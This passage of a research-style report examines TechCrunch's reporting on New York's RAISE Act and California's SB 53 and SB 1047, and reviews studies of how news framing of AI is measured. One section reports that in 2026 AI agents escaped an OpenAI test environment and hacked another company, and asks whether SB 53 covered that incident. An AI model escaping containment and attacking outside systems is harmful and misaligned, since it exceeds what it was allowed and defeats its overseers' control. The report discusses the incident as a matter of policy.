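New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, eight days after Trump's order against state laws. The act resembles SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report a serious incident. The legislature's version would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed fines of up to $30 million. Hochul negotiated the removal of the ban and a lower maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

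Anthony Ha covered the signing for TechCrunch. A later summary of the law cites his article for the industry's lobbying against the bill, OpenAI and Anthropic's support for the final law, and an industry-backed political fund's plan to campaign against Alex Bores, one of the bill's sponsors. The fund's backers included Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, so TechCrunch did report here on political spending by the kinds of investors and companies it usually covers. No similar quotation has turned up from its reporting on SB 53 or the executive orders.

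### Did SB 53 miss an AI hacking incident?

In 2026, AI agents got out of a test environment at OpenAI and hacked another company. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state did not consider the incident serious enough to require a report under SB 53. Wiener said Newsom should have signed the original bill.

The limits on which incidents must be reported are a likely reason for the gap, and SB 1047's audits might have caught a weakness in the testing arrangements. But an attack that caused no mass casualties and less than $500 million in damage probably wouldn't have counted as a critical harm under SB 1047 either. The older bill would have given the state more information about how developers prepared for such failures, but it might not have prevented this one.

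In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The following month, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend new safety rules by 16 November. He wanted proposals for outside evaluators at AI companies, independent checks of their safety frameworks, wider incident reporting and a "kill switch" (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The order did not itself require developers to install a kill switch.

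## Did its framing favour industry or safety advocates?

Nobody appears to have measured whether TechCrunch's reporting on AI regulation favoured one side. A study of ten technology sites found TechCrunch's AI articles fairly positive in tone, but an article can be positive about AI and still make a good case for regulating it. The rest of the evidence comes from research on newspapers and from the few TechCrunch passages and headlines that other writers have quoted.

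### How researchers measure framing

Framing is a journalist's choice of what to stress, whom to quote and what to present as the point in dispute. Researchers usually study it through content analysis. They collect articles by a fixed rule, have trained coders answer the same questions about each one, and count the answers. They also check how often the coders agree, because a result that depends on who did the coding is unreliable.

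An assessment of TechCrunch's framing should record who gets to speak. *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) uses the term "standing" for being able to argue one's own case in the coverage rather than only being discussed by others. The order of speakers also matters, because a reader who stops after two paragraphs may meet only one side. Labels matter too. *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) notes that The New York Times called people from technology companies "AI experts" but a Berkeley professor an "outside expert".

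Coding whose terms define the dispute is harder. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, Wiener presented SB 1047 as putting into law the protections that industry leaders had called for, which makes the dispute about whether companies will keep their word. Andreessen Horowitz wrote in an open letter, which Fortune (2024) quoted that July, that the bill would "stifle open-source AI development", which makes the dispute about how much innovation California is willing to lose. Fortune also said the argument could look at first glance like a clash between "doomers" and "accelerationists". A reporter who adopts those labels presents a dispute about audits and liability as one about temperament.

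Coders can also note whether a reporter checked a disputed claim or just added a quote from the other side. A reporter who heard that SB 1047 would regulate startups could have looked up the bill's $100 million threshold, as Brookings did. Quoting a supporter's denial would not have shown readers who was right. But the claim that the bill would discourage companies from releasing open models was a prediction that nobody could look up, so quoting both sides on it was reasonable.

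An invented example shows how much room this leaves. Suppose a state senate committee votes 7 to 2 for a bill that would make developers of AI models costing more than $100 million hire a safety auditor every year. A trade association says each audit would cost $2 million. A safety group says three of the five companies affected have never published their test results. One reporter writes:

> AI developers could soon have to pay $2 million a year for safety audits, their trade association warned on Tuesday, after a senate committee backed the plan by 7 votes to 2. A safety group said three of the five companies affected had never published their test results.

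Another writes:

> Three of the five companies that a new AI bill would cover have never published their safety test results, according to a safety group. The bill, which a senate committee backed on Tuesday by 7 votes to 2, would make them hire an outside auditor every year. Their trade association said each audit would cost $2 million.

The two invented stories frame the problem differently, as the cost in one and the companies' secrecy in the other. Both are accurate and cite one source from each side, so counting sources would rate them as equally balanced. Neither reporter points out that $2 million is less than 2% of the cost of any model the bill covers, which would have helped readers more than a third source.

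### What studies of AI news have found

Early research found that industry set much of the agenda for AI coverage. *How uncritical news coverage feeds the AI hype machine* (Nieman Lab, 2024), by Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, summarizes the institute's 2018 study of British media. In that study, nearly 60% of articles on AI were tied to industry products, initiatives or announcements, and 33% of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from academia. The article also cites Canadian researchers who found that newspapers treated AI more as business news than as science, and a review of 30 studies, most of which found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". Most of this work predates the surge of reporting on chatbots.

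Barakat found that 67% of the people quoted in New York Times articles about AI from January to March 2024 worked in commercial technology. Of the people mentioned, 61% did, and only 3.5% came from civil society groups. Barakat doesn't give the number of articles, and works for a firm that wants reporters to use a wider range of sources. The figures also cover AI news of every kind. Reporters covering a new product will naturally quote the company that made it, so the industry share could be quite different in stories about legislation.

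*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) linked the sources in news articles to the articles' tone. Three graduate students coded 208 articles from The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal, published between July 2021 and June 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release. Benefits of AI dominated in 46% of the articles and costs, such as risks and failures, in 37%. Benefits dominated in 58% of the Journal's articles but only 29% of the Post's.

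The type of source made at least as much difference:

| Source cited in the article | Articles | Mostly costs | Mostly benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company or business | 155 | 30% | 51% |
| Expert outside a company | 134 | 34% | 43% |
| Former company employee | 32 | 56% | 31% |
| Government or politician | 35 | 63% | 14% |
| Activist | 8 | 88% | 13% |

Many articles cited several kinds of source, so they appear in more than one row. The table also can't show that the sources caused the tone. A reporter investigating police surveillance is more likely to call an activist than one reviewing a translation app, but the surveillance story would be critical either way. Still, the table suggests that news about regulation, which often quotes politicians, may be more critical of AI than the rest of a newspaper's AI coverage.

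*The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026), the newest of these studies, finds more caution. It covers 12,924 articles published between January 2022 and September 2024 by 12 outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Roughly 8,900 were about AI, and the rest served as a comparison. The study used two language models to identify the moral of each story and rate its tone. North American stories about AI stressed risk, scepticism and greed more than those from elsewhere, and were 15 percentage points more likely to have a cautionary moral.

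Most of that gap seems to reflect the more negative tone of North American news in general. It shrank to 5 points once Piper and Pearman accounted for that tone. They estimated that a North American article had a 33% chance of being negative if it was about AI and a 41% chance if it was not.

These results call for some care. Piper and Pearman counted words such as "security" and "trust" as signs of caution, so a story praising a secure product might count as cautious. They also asked the models how each story portrayed AI, even when the story was about something else, which makes the comparison with other news less reliable.

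### How industry sources and caution fit together

The three newspapers that Vicsek and colleagues studied are among Piper and Pearman's four North American ones, so the two sets of findings need to be compatible. They are, partly because a reporter can quote a company without adopting its view. In 52 of the 208 articles, everyone cited had a stake in the AI product under discussion. Benefits dominated in 71% of these articles, but costs dominated in 21%, and a close reading showed that the journalists had supplied the criticism themselves. Journalists did this much more often at The New York Times than at The Wall Street Journal.

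Zai and colleagues found that journalists' own views were even more prominent. Their coders read 1,588 articles from eight American, British, German and Swiss newspapers and noted who gave each interpretation of AI. Journalists gave 62.6% of the interpretations and business people 13.4%. A study that counted only quotations would therefore miss most of the interpretations.

"Cautionary" is also relative here. North American news was more negative about AI than news from the other regions, but Piper and Pearman estimate that about two-thirds of its AI stories were neutral or positive.

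Industry sources disagreed about SB 1047. Anthropic ended up cautiously in favour of the bill, while Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against it. An article that quoted only industry sources could therefore lean either way. To judge the framing of a dispute over regulation, researchers would have to record each speaker's position on the law as well as their employer.

### Technology news sites, including TechCrunch

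None of those newspaper studies includes TechCrunch. There is less research on specialist technology sites, but it gives more reason to expect a bias towards industry. *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (2024) reports that products dominated AI coverage even more in two specialist outlets than in the general press, and that the specialist outlets' topics suggested they avoided social issues. It attributes this partly to reporters who are short of time relying on material from public relations agencies. That might apply to some of TechCrunch's product news, but it fits poorly with a reporter like Lomas, who covered policy for years.

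*A Longitudinal Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Coverage in Technology-Focused News Media* (2025) examined 22,230 articles published between 2006 and July 2024 in the AI sections of ten sites, including Wired, The Verge and Engadget. TechCrunch supplied the most articles. Software divided each article into short passages, estimated how negative, neutral or positive each passage was, and averaged the results. Neutral language was the most common overall, but TechCrunch and Hackaday, a site for electronics hobbyists, both had "large proportions of positive sentiment". Gizmodo's coverage was more negative than positive.

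TechCrunch's result may reflect how many funding stories it publishes. The researchers also sorted the articles by topic, and for 2016 to 2022 the 50 most common words in the investment topic include "techcrunch", along with "startup", "round" and "raise". A report that a startup has raised $20 million is good news almost by definition, so a site that publishes many such reports will look positive about AI however it covers the state legislature. This is a simpler explanation than TechCrunch's income from advertising and events, whose influence the study doesn't test.

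The study has one finding on regulation, for the ten sites combined. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, negative tone rose more steeply in articles on governance and regulation than in articles on any other topic the researchers tracked. They don't report a separate result for TechCrunch, and one would be hard to interpret because an article about the harm AI does and an article about the harm a law might do would both count as negative, although the first supports regulation and the second opposes it.

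The software is another weak point because its developers trained it on about 58 million tweets, which differ greatly from news reports on legislation. Zai and colleagues compared a different program with human coders on the same newspaper articles. The coders rated most views of AI's progress and economic effects as favourable, while the program rated most as unfavourable. Zai and colleagues attributed the difference to the program's poor handling of context.

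The sample also ends in July 2024, so it misses the most relevant period, when SB 1047 was amended in August and then vetoed. It leaves out any article that TechCrunch didn't place in its AI section, which could include some of its reporting on legislation.

### Has anyone criticized TechCrunch's AI policy coverage?

No known criticism from safety advocates, industry or media critics names TechCrunch's AI policy coverage. Critics of technology journalism in general accuse it of opposite biases.

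Sam Harnett thinks reporters are too kind to industry. In *Words Matter* (2020), Harnett argued that admiring coverage of companies such as Uber and TaskRabbit helped win over the public and regulators. In the WNYC Studios interview *How Tech Journalists Are Fueling the AI Hype Machine*, Harnett described the reaction to AI coverage as "Here we go again". The comparison is relevant to AI law because the earlier complaint was partly about the coverage's effect on regulators. But Harnett's chapter is about an earlier group of companies, so it can't show that reporters treated AI bills the same way.

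Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher, thinks the press has been too kind to people who warn of catastrophe. Techdirt's *2024* repeats her claim that fear of human extinction from AI, promoted with money from the effective altruism movement, took over media coverage in 2023. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* cites a June 2023 Time magazine cover that read "THE END OF HUMANITY", and argues that reporters should tell readers more about the communities behind such warnings. Nielsen acknowledged sensational stories but concluded that the research as a whole showed coverage led by industry. Nielsen's conclusion is better supported for AI news in general up to 2022, but less secure for 2023, when coverage grew quickly and the early studies of headlines found both promises and alarm.

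There is slight evidence that an opponent of SB 1047 found TechCrunch fair. Dean Ball, who had criticized the bill since its first draft, called it "fundamentally flawed" in Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*. In the same post, he sent readers to a TechCrunch article for "a broader summary on the bill and the debate surrounding it", which he probably would not have done if he thought the article was propaganda for the other side. But this was only one link, and he may just have wanted a convenient summary.

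### Why quotations in other outlets can't settle it

TechCrunch interviewed both Wiener and Nixon, and the Columbia Journalism Review quoted from both interviews. Those quotations don't show whether TechCrunch's coverage was balanced, because the magazine chose which ones to use. It could have quoted one opponent and one supporter of the bill even if TechCrunch had interviewed 18 opponents and two supporters.

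Other outlets also need to credit TechCrunch when they quote an exclusive TechCrunch interview with a senator, but they can quote Y Combinator's letter directly, because anyone could read it. TechCrunch might therefore have quoted the letter in every article without later accounts showing it. Readers of a borrowed quotation also can't tell where it appeared in the original story or whether the reporter went on to correct it.

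The headlines that others have cited are slightly better evidence, because they show TechCrunch's own wording. The four on SB 1047 lean towards the bill's supporters, because two quoted critics of OpenAI's position and none quoted an opponent of the bill. The phrase "bill to prevent AI disasters" also describes the bill by its purpose, whereas an opponent might have written "bill to regulate AI developers".

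Four headlines from less than two weeks are a weak basis for a verdict, though. OpenAI's opposition and Musk's support were both surprising, and any news site would probably have led with them. A fair test would code every article TechCrunch published on SB 1047 by the same rules.
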